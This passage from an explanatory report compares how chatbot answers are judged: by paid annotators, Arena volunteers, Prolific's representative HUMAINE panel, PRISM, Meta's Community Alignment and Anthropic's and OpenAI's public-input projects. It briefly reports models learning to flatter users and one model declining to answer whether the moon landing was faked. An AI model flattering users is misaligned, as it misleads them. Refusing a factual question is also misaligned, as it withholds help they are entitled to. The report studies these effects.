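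Other companies have given different instructions. According to Chalkidis, Alibaba's criteria for its Qwen2.5 models included conciseness, whereas the volunteers preferred long answers. For its early models, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Those workers and Meta's annotators for Llama 2 also wrote their own prompts instead of working through a list. But the job required them to ask something, and they may not have needed the answer. Scale's Showdown comes closer to open voting, because its contributors decide what to ask and whether to vote.

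### One question, two verdicts

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot why Einstein failed mathematics at school. Answer A explains in two sentences that he didn't, and that he had taught himself calculus by age 15. Answer B accepts the story. It spends a full page, divided by headings, on how Einstein overcame his bad marks, and ends with good advice on encouraging a child who struggles with mathematics.

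If the parent is a volunteer on Arena, they will probably vote for B, because they believe the story, have a child who is struggling, and get useful advice only from B. An annotator sees the same question in a queue and knows nothing about the child. Under OpenAI's evaluation rules, the annotator should choose A, which corrects the false assumption, over B, which is long and wrong about its main point. Under the rule for the training data, which put helpfulness first, the same annotator might well have chosen B for its advice.

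The annotator's verdict under the evaluation rules is more accurate, but the parent still has no advice. This problem is common when people judge answers to questions they didn't ask. About 80 percent of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted.

The best answer would correct the story and then give the advice, but it isn't on the screen, so neither rater can choose it. Hired annotators can supply a better answer if the company asks them to. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 could edit the answer they had chosen, which gave the developers a third, better answer to train on.

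The two kinds of judgment sometimes conflict. When Han and colleagues trained a Meta chatbot to earn more hearts from users, it scored lower on a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments. But hiring raters doesn't automatically keep a model from learning to flatter. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic's paid crowdworkers showed a slightly stronger preference for answers that supported the user than Arena's voters did overall.

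### What companies disclose about annotators

Companies now publish much less about their annotators than OpenAI did in 2022. Chalkidis examined documents that five companies had released over about three years and found that most of the detail came from the earliest papers. The crowdworkers for Anthropic's first models all lived in the United States, 68 percent were White, and about 80 percent were 45 or younger. Google disclosed little about the human raters for its Gemma models except that they had compared pairs of answers.

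*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies points for what they disclose, including who supplies their human-made data, what instructions those people get, and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI scored zero on all of these for its o3 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It could have earned the point for pay, location and protections by stating that it didn't know. The 13 companies in the index averaged 40 points out of 100 across all topics, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

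Anthropic says it trained Claude 4 partly on data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors", according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. In the later system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas excerpts, the company promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow safe workplace practices. The excerpt gives no wages or countries.

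Job advertisements are more informative about pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, the medians for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. In *Geophysics Expert*, a listing on the same site, the staffing company Mercor offered $80 to $90 an hour for a geophysicist to design and review tests based on mineral exploration data.

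Annotators can earn less than an advertised rate suggests, because projects can end without notice. Ifeng's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes Katya, a writer who had lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor hired her, paused her project two days after she started and then cancelled it. The American union CWA also disputes the common belief that US data workers are well paid while companies send the badly paid work abroad.

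bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid part of this workforce as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. These people are partly self-selected too, since someone has to want the work at the wage on offer before a company can choose them. A doctor with a full practice is unlikely to apply, and so is a retired bus driver.

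### From ratings to rubrics

Many of these specialists now do more than choose between answers. According to Ifeng, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs and a model can learn by trial and error. No such test existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) likewise describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

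On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Katya never learned which AI company the work was for. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

Such a list is called a rubric. A language model can check a new answer against each item and add up the points. The total can then serve as the reward in training. For the question about Einstein, a rubric might give 5 points for correcting the story, 3 for practical advice and 1 for keeping the answer short. A gets 6 points and B gets 3, while a short answer that both corrected the story and gave practical advice would get all 9. Training with a rubric can therefore reward an answer that neither model gave, whereas a vote only compares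 A with B.

The result still depends on who sets the points. If advice earns 5 points and correcting the story earns 3, B beats A by 5 to 4. Anyone who can read the rubric can at least see this choice, but outsiders usually don't have access because the rubrics belong to the companies that pay for them.

Some paid annotators still do ordinary rating. On her next project, Katya judged other people's conversations with chatbots, for example on whether the tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

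### Whose opinions the models reflected

Instructions about truth help less on questions of opinion, where the annotators' own views may influence the model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each option, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

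For each question, the match between a model and a group is:

match = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of answers must shift along the scale to match the other. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while a model that always picks the last scores 0. The researchers averaged these scores over all the questions.

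The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model without human feedback, with text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Without feedback, the model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes. After feedback, it was closest to liberals and people on high incomes, and other results showed a similar shift towards the well educated. But the trained model matched every group in the table less well, including liberals, which is left out when people summarise the finding, as they often do, as human feedback making models liberal. The trained model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, while people in any real group disagree.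 Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues also note that the groups the OpenAI models matched best resemble InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. This is weak evidence that the contractors caused the shift. The published survey results don't cover the contractors' income, religion or politics, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the models trained without feedback, so such training doesn't always cause this shift.

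All nine models matched Americans aged 65 and over poorly, and no one of that age answered the contractors' survey. But the models trained without human feedback had the same weakness, so at least part of it must come from their training text.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually helped a little but didn't remove the differences between groups. The study covered only American opinions and used only multiple-choice questions, and a model may express different views in conversation.

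*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the question beyond the United States. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, cites work by Durmus and colleagues as showing that deployed models' views are closer to those of Western audiences. If annotators simply passed on their own opinions, this would be odd, since about half of the contractors in OpenAI's survey were Filipino, Bangladeshi or Indian. The comparison is rough because these studies covered different models, but it suggests that the training text and the company's instructions matter at least as much as the raters' backgrounds.

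### Annotators who use AI

A company that pays for human judgment may get a chatbot's instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical texts. They estimated that the workers had used AI for 33 to 46 percent of the summaries, according to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*.

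A later study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at around 30 percent when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other, which is a problem for anyone studying how people differ.

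Both studies looked at writing tasks. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, so annotators have less to gain from using AI, but a click also leaves no text to check for signs of it. There seems to be no public estimate of how many preference annotators let a chatbot choose for them.

Sometimes AI help is part of the procedure. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, language models labeled answers alongside people. The models received the human annotators' guideline without the sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those about web search, so the human annotators could apparently consult both. Such help may well make annotators more accurate on factual questions, but on questions of taste it can replace their preferences with the model's.

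Showing annotators a model's suggestions can also make models look better than they are. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers gave crowdworkers a language model's suggestions for subjective labels and studied the effect of using the resulting labels to judge models. Suppose a model agrees with independent annotators 70 percent of the time. If the annotators see its suggestions and accept 30 percent of them without thinking, measured agreement rises to 0.7 × 70 + 30 = 79 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

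Volunteers have less reason to do this because nobody pays them per vote.

### Control or real needs

The main argument for hired raters is control. A company can find a cardiologist to judge answers about heart drugs, give her time to check the facts, and ask a colleague for a second opinion. It can also assign work that few volunteers would do systematically. For its early models, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and mark the more harmful answer in each pair. Arena can't assign its visitors such a task or make them read both answers.

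Volunteers know what they wanted from an answer. The parent in the example knows about the child, and no instruction can give an annotator that knowledge. Volunteers can also reveal that a company's standard is wrong, for example if annotators follow it and reward hedging that users find useless. *Users as Annotators* (2025) explores how developers could learn from comparisons that users make.

Volunteers also supply votes in numbers that would be expensive to buy. The Berkeley students who checked Arena's votes took three to five minutes per battle. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in an advertisement Katya saw some weeks before she applied to Mercor, a four-minute judgment costs $3. Arena collected 50 million votes in the eight months to January 2026, and buying that many judgments would cost $150 million. A company would need far fewer careful judgments to compare two models, but it would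 struggle to pay for the same variety of questions.

Choosing the raters or recruiting more of them does not make the group representative. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their researchers, contractors or customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave. They suggested that different groups could one day have models trained on their own preferences, but warned that these models might still affect people outside those groups, and that someone would have to decide which groups to include.

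## Representative samples: what changes when raters are chosen to match a population

Opinion pollsters routinely choose respondents to match a population. They decide which people a result should describe, such as all adults in a country, recruit from every group, and then correct each group's share of the results. Nobody chose Arena's volunteers or OpenAI's contractors this way, but Prolific, a British company that pays people to take part in online studies, has used the method for a chatbot ranking called HUMAINE.

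### How HUMAINE collects verdicts

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report on 23,404 people who compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups, each defined by age, ethnicity or politics. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups. The political groups were Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US and supporters of five parties in the UK. According to Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company aimed for about 1,000 people in each group. Someone who belonged to several groups could take part once for each.

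A participant picks a topic and writes to two unnamed models at once. Both get the same messages, so neither gets easier follow-up questions. The conversation must last at least three turns, and the median was six, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. Another language model checks for one-word or copied messages. Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6 percent of participants.

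The participant then picks a winner or declares a tie, both overall and on four criteria: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapts to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. Prolific derived the four criteria from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 scales. The ratings were so closely related that Prolific could not separate task performance from reasoning. Either models good at one are also good at the other, or people who like a model rate it higher on everything.

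The task takes about 15 minutes, and Prolific pays £9 an hour, or £2.25 per task. At that rate, pay for the roughly 24,000 comparisons would have come to about £54,000.

### From 22 groups to a population

Recruiting similar numbers from each group gives small groups more than their share of the sample. Asian Americans, for example, are a much smaller part of the US population than White Americans. Petrova and colleagues therefore estimate how each group judges each model, then weight the estimates by each group's share of the population, a step called post-stratification.

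They use an extended Bradley-Terry model with room for ties. For a given rater, the advantage of model i over model j is:

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j)/√3

Here θ is a model's basic strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnic group and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The chances of each outcome are:

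P(i wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

The number ν sets how common ties are, and each criterion has its own.

Suppose model X is 0.10 stronger than model Y, and its age adjustment is +0.15 for people under 35, 0 for those aged 35 to 54 and −0.15 for those aged 55 or over. All other adjustments are zero, and ν is 0.22, so about one verdict in ten is a tie. For a younger rater, η is 0.10 + 0.15/√3, or about 0.19, so the rater picks X 53 percent of the time and Y 37 percent. For an older rater, η is about 0.01, so the rater picks X 46 percent of the time and Y 44 percent.

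Post-stratification replaces the individual rater's adjustments with the population's average:

θ_population = θ + (1/√3) × Σ w_g u_g

The sum runs over all the groups, and w_g is a group's share of the population. If 28 percent of adults are under 35 and 40 percent are 55 or over, X's average adjustment is 0.28 × 0.15 − 0.40 × 0.15 = −0.018. Its lead falls from 0.10 to about 0.09, or 31 points on Arena's scale. Among volunteers of whom 75 percent are under 35 and 5 percent are 55 or over, the lead would be 0.16, or 56 points.

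The model is also hierarchical, so it estimates how much groups differ in general along with each group's own adjustments. If age groups show no consistent pattern, it shrinks all the age adjustments towards zero, so that a few odd verdicts don't look like a group's taste. But because it starts from the assumption that groups differ little, it can understate a real difference in a group with few comparisons.

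Petrova and colleagues say the weights come from census data. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political shares must come from another source.

### Age mattered most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 came next, but they were too close to separate with confidence.

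To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

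Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly equal and a few verdicts can swap their places. But chance probably doesn't explain why age stands out. Each country has only three age groups, so each group has more data than most of the ethnic and political groups, and its rankings should be steadier.

Prolific says the group differences were not large enough to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, likewise told VentureBeat that controlling for the audience produces "a slightly different leaderboard".

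Older people also found it harder to choose. Ties for overall winner rose from 9.7 percent among people under 35 to 12.5 percent among those aged 55 or over. Ties on task performance rose from 32 to 39 percent.

On trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of all verdicts were ties. The models may be equally trustworthy, or raters may have had no reason to think about safety in a conversation about, for example, football. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing this criterion with conversations designed to raise such issues.

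The many ties make headlines about trust easy to misread. VentureBeat reported that Google's trust score rose from 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in a later round with 26,000 users. These scores measure how often each model ranked first across demographic groups, not the share of users who trusted it. When most verdicts are ties, a model can rank first with a small lead in the remaining verdicts.

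Rankings also depended on the criterion. Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for communication style. The paper is inconsistent about which model led on communication style. One passage puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every criterion, but another puts DeepSeek V3 first for communication style.

### Representative people, unusual questions

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, later classified 71.5 percent of the conversations as information seeking, 10.5 percent as personal advice, 2.7 percent as project planning, 2.4 percent as technical assistance and 2.2 percent as help with a decision. The most common subject was health, at 12.9 percent, followed by sport. On Arena, about a quarter of prompts involved code.

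HUMAINE's mix of conversations doesn't match ordinary chatbot use either. In the ChatGPT study, information seeking made up 21.3 percent of messages and writing made up 28.1 percent. In HUMAINE, the five types above account for 89.3 percent of conversations, which leaves 10.7 percent for writing, coding, tutoring and everything else. The studies used different categories, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap.

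The task is a more likely reason. Prolific told participants to choose any topic relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Someone who opens ChatGPT to improve a letter already has the letter, but a paid participant has to think of something to say, and a question is easiest to think of. A sample can therefore match the population in age, ethnicity and politics and still produce conversations that few people would have had otherwise.

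GPT-4.1 classified 92.6 percent of the conversations as having achieved their purpose. If almost any model could answer these questions, participants would have had to choose largely on style. That may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly led the participants' ranking but was 13th on HELM, a set of technical tests.

### The same models on Arena

HUMAINE offers the most direct check so far on whether Arena's ranking depends on its self-selected voters. Prolific published HUMAINE's first results in September 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Here are top 10 AI models that surpass ChatGPT* (2025), and LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* lists Arena's ranks from that autumn. The table also includes the ranks Arena (2026) gave the same models a year later. HUMAINE's top five ranks are from Petrova and colleagues, and its other ranks are from BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT,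 According To Users*.

| Model | HUMAINE, 2025 | Arena, autumn 2025 | Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 2 | 36 | 177 |
| Magistral Medium | 3 | 116 | 293 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 12 | 160 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 14 | 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 18 | 161 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 13 | 152 |
| Kimi K2 | 20 | 11 | 140 or 142 |
| Llama 4 | 23 | 86 or 95 | 260 or 270 |

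Two ranks appear where Arena lists two versions of a model and BGR doesn't specify which one HUMAINE used. Arena ranks hundreds of models and HUMAINE only 28, so the order within each column matters more than the numbers.

Both rankings put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, though it tied with other models on Arena, but they otherwise have little in common. Kimi K2 was second among these nine models on Arena and eighth in HUMAINE, while Magistral Medium was last on Arena and third in HUMAINE. The correlation between the two orders in 2025 is about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Nine models is a very small sample, and most of them come from the top of HUMAINE's table, which tends to lower the correlation.

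Chance is unlikely to explain the largest reversals. BGR reports 1,400 to 2,300 comparisons per model in HUMAINE, which should be enough to tell third place from 20th. Arena's order for these nine models also hardly changed in the following year.

The traits that HUMAINE records don't explain the differences between its ranking and Arena's. Magistral Medium was a favourite of people under 35 in HUMAINE, so it should have done especially well on Arena if Arena's voters are younger than the general public, as people often assume. It ranked between first and tenth across HUMAINE's age groups, and no reweighting of those groups would bring it close to its place on Arena.

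Differences in topic probably explain part of the gap. DeepSeek V3 ranked 36th overall on Arena but ninth in one of its category rankings. Magistral Medium, however, ranked no higher than 64th in any category. HUMAINE also requires longer conversations, and the two platforms may have run the models with different settings. Arena can adjust its ranks for length and formatting, but HUMAINE does not, so long, well-formatted answers could have helped a model in HUMAINE.

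HUMAINE's results partly resemble those of compar:IA, the French government's voting site. In both, a Mistral model and Google's light Flash models did well, while Anthropic's models did less well. Claude's best places in HUMAINE were 11th and 12th, according to Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*. Yet compar:IA's voters are volunteers, like Arena's. Most of them, like most of HUMAINE's participants, seem to be members of the general public with everyday questions, so Arena may be unusual more because of its technical audience and prompts than because its voters are volunteers.

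Arena's ranking may not hold for a wider public with everyday questions. But HUMAINE differed from Arena in its participants, questions and procedure, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference in rankings comes from self-selection. A cleaner test would show Prolific's participants the prompts and answers from Arena's battles and compare their verdicts with the original votes. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

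### A panel is also a group of volunteers

Prolific recruits from people who have signed up to do online studies for money, not from a population register, so participants have already selected themselves before anyone chooses the sample. A retired teacher who joins such a panel and agrees to chat with two AI models for 15 minutes may be quite unlike other retired teachers. The selection still differs from Arena's, because panel members needn't have any interest in AI, and Prolific can invite more people from a group that has too few members in the sample.

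Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result. Three of its employees wrote the HUMAINE paper, and the company sells human evaluations and preference data to AI developers. Sinha (2025), in *Product Updates*, wrote that leading AI laboratories had needed Prolific's experts to evaluate their models. Evidence that open voting gives misleading results is good advertising for a firm that sells recruited raters. Prolific has published its data, so other researchers can check the calculations.

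### PRISM and Community Alignment

HUMAINE covers two rich, mostly English-speaking countries. An earlier project, PRISM, includes people from 75 countries. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published it in 2024, with feedback on 21 models from 1,500 people, including samples matched to the census in the US and the UK. PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues concluded that developers need to think carefully about whose feedback they use for which purpose.

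The conversations date from November and December 2023, according to *prism alignment*, a copy of the data on the Hugging Face website. Participants gave marks out of 100 for several qualities. One person who asked what could be done about wealth inequality gave 95 for fluency, 86 for factuality and 88 for safety. Unlike votes, marks show how strongly people feel, but two people who feel the same way may give different marks.

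The models in PRISM are long out of date, and its 1,500 people come from 75 countries, an average of only 20 per country. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset about values, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and containing too little variety in values.

The answers people choose between may be too similar, a problem that better sampling can't solve. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers at Meta surveyed about 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The people's preferences varied significantly more than the models' answers. The researchers call the models' uniformity "algorithmic monoculture".

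Even a perfectly representative group of raters can only choose among the answers a model writes. Suppose 30 percent of them would like advice about a family quarrel to put duty to parents first, but the model writes such an answer only 2 percent of the time. If a developer asks the model for four answers, at least one will be of this kind in about 8 percent of cases (1 − 0.98⁴). In the other 92 percent, those raters have to choose between answers they don't want. Their votes then reflect smaller preferences, perhaps about length or tone, and a reward model can't learn from them what the raters would have liked.

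Meta's solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear. A simple way to do this is to ask the model for several answers that reflect different values, instead of asking it the same question several times. The researchers found that preference-training methods learned people's differing tastes better from these sets.

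They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see whether people mostly agree or are split, which they can't see from Arena's single vote per battle.

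Community Alignment isn't a sample of everyday use either. According to *PLURAL*, Meta told participants to bring up subjects that mattered to them or reflected their values, such as religion, family or politics, and supplied some of the prompts. After *PLURAL* removed the supplied prompts, 53,988 rows remained for India and 32,648 for Brazil, far more than PRISM has for one country.

As noted earlier, Community Alignment's annotators had a much weaker preference than Arena's voters for answers that support the user. The annotators were chosen more carefully, but the way Meta generated the answers also gave them a more varied set to choose from. Either difference could have weakened the preference.

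### What reweighting cannot repair

Arena could post-stratify its votes if it asked voters about themselves. This would correct for the traits it recorded, but only if the voters in each group resemble the non-voters in that group.

Suppose half of the people in every age group use chatbots at work. These users choose model X over model Y 60 percent of the time, while everyone else chooses X 40 percent of the time, so the two models are tied in the population. If 90 percent of Arena's voters use chatbots at work, X gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 percent of the votes. Reweighting by age leaves the figure at 58 percent, because people who use chatbots at work are overrepresented equally in every age group. A panel in which 70 percent use chatbots at work would still give X 54 percent. In Meng's formula, an error remains as long as voting and opinion are correlated within the groups.

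None of HUMAINE's 22 groups is defined by education, income, experience with chatbots or sex, although VentureBeat reports that the ranking controls for sex. Petrova and colleagues list gender, education and socioeconomic status as traits they could add.

Weighting up a very small group is possible, but it makes the result much less precise. In the crowd with 75 percent under 35, 20 percent aged 35 to 54 and 5 percent older, each older person's vote would have to count eight times to bring the group up to 40 percent. If opinions vary about equally within the three groups, 10,000 such votes are only as precise as about 2,600 votes from a sample with the right proportions. With equal numbers in each age group, weighting would be equivalent to losing only about 2 percent of the votes, which is a good reason to recruit by group from the start.

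Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is undefined when the sample share is zero. HUMAINE has no participants from India or Nigeria, and none who stay offline. The preferences of people in these groups might resemble those of the participants, but HUMAINE has no data to test this.

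A sample can also include very few people with a particular combination of traits. HUMAINE has only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party. The calculation adds the adjustment for Black participants to the one for Reform supporters, which assumes that the combination has no effect of its own. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption using how often people declared a tie. In the US, the tie rate for every combination of two traits was within 2 percentage points of the prediction. In the UK, the rate for one combination of ethnicity and party was off by 8.5 points, though they warn that the small sample may be the reason.

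Recording raters' traits is useful even when the weights are imperfect. Because HUMAINE records ethnicity, Khalaf and colleagues could test their robust lotteries on ethnic groups, and the results were similar to those for Arena's language groups.

Someone also has to choose which population to match. HUMAINE's weights are meant to match the US and UK public, including people who never use a chatbot. A developer might care more about its current customers, a hospital about its patients, and the Indian government about people who speak Hindi or Tamil. Each choice would require different weights and could put a different model first.

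## Deliberative methods: asking a public for principles instead of votes

Deliberative methods ask a selected public what makes an answer good, whereas even a panel that matches the population perfectly only chooses between finished answers. Participants judge general rules, such as "AI should be respectful", or hard cases, such as a manager who asks a chatbot how to avoid hiring women. In some projects, they first read briefing papers and discuss the issues.

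Participants in a deliberative project have to decide whether chatbots should praise bad poems in general, whereas a volunteer who prefers the chatbot that calls a mediocre poem moving judges only one answer. The project produces written principles that anyone can read and dispute, while a reward model's standard is encoded in numerical parameters that are hard to read. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes this as an advantage over "opaque choices by crowdworkers".

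### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, began the best-documented project of this kind in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the views of 1,002 Americans into training rules for a language model.

A survey company recruited adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represents Americans who had already heard something about the technology.

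The participants used Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups. People read short statements by other participants and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements, but they can't reply to anyone. In this case, they could add statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

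The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, along with requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Polis then sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the sample.) Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

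GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The formula favours statements that both groups accept. If 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement, the statement scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. If everyone in the large group and 60 percent of the small one agree with another statement, its overall support is also 86 percent, but it scores only 0.60.

The researchers worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, mainly because a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with the existing training method. The cut-off fell at 0.723, which would include the first statement in the example and exclude the second.

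Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained two models the same way, except that a language model judged responses by the public's principles for one and by Anthropic's for the other. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the public's principles affected only part of the first model's feedback.

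#### How the two models compared

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
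| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use a scale like Arena's, with an older Claude model at zero. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent, but the gap in harmlessness is just large enough to be statistically significant. At that gap, raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's principles about 53 percent of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.) Paid annotators from Surge AI rated both models.

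The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social bias, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political opinion polls, however, its answers matched the views of every part of the US political spectrum 2 to 3 points less well than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The representative sample had asked for impartiality, which keeps a model from giving the answers the sample itself would give.

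Two of the public's principles conflict with what Arena's voters reward. One is that the model should give "clear and concise answers", and the other is that it should avoid information it can't give with high confidence. Arena's voters prefer longer, less tentative answers. The two groups are different, so this doesn't prove that anyone votes against their own principles. But someone can easily endorse brevity in general and still choose the longer answer about orchids because it looks more thorough.

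### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from cases instead of rules. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking.

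OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review, and compared the model's rankings with theirs. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree 50 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

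The 80 percent is how often the ranking model agreed with participants, not the share of the Spec that people approve of. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model read the Spec. The model might therefore have agreed with participants fairly often whatever the Spec said. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec.

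OpenAI tried two methods to close the gaps. In one, a language model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher's method was slower but picked up nuances that the automatic one missed, for example in a conversation with indirect signs of suicidal intent.

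OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's wording for three of the decisions, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same outcomes.

| What participants favoured | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the party, politician or campaign | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
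| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant.

#### Criteria instead of rankings

In January 2026, the company released more of the material. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants rated possible features of an answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own.

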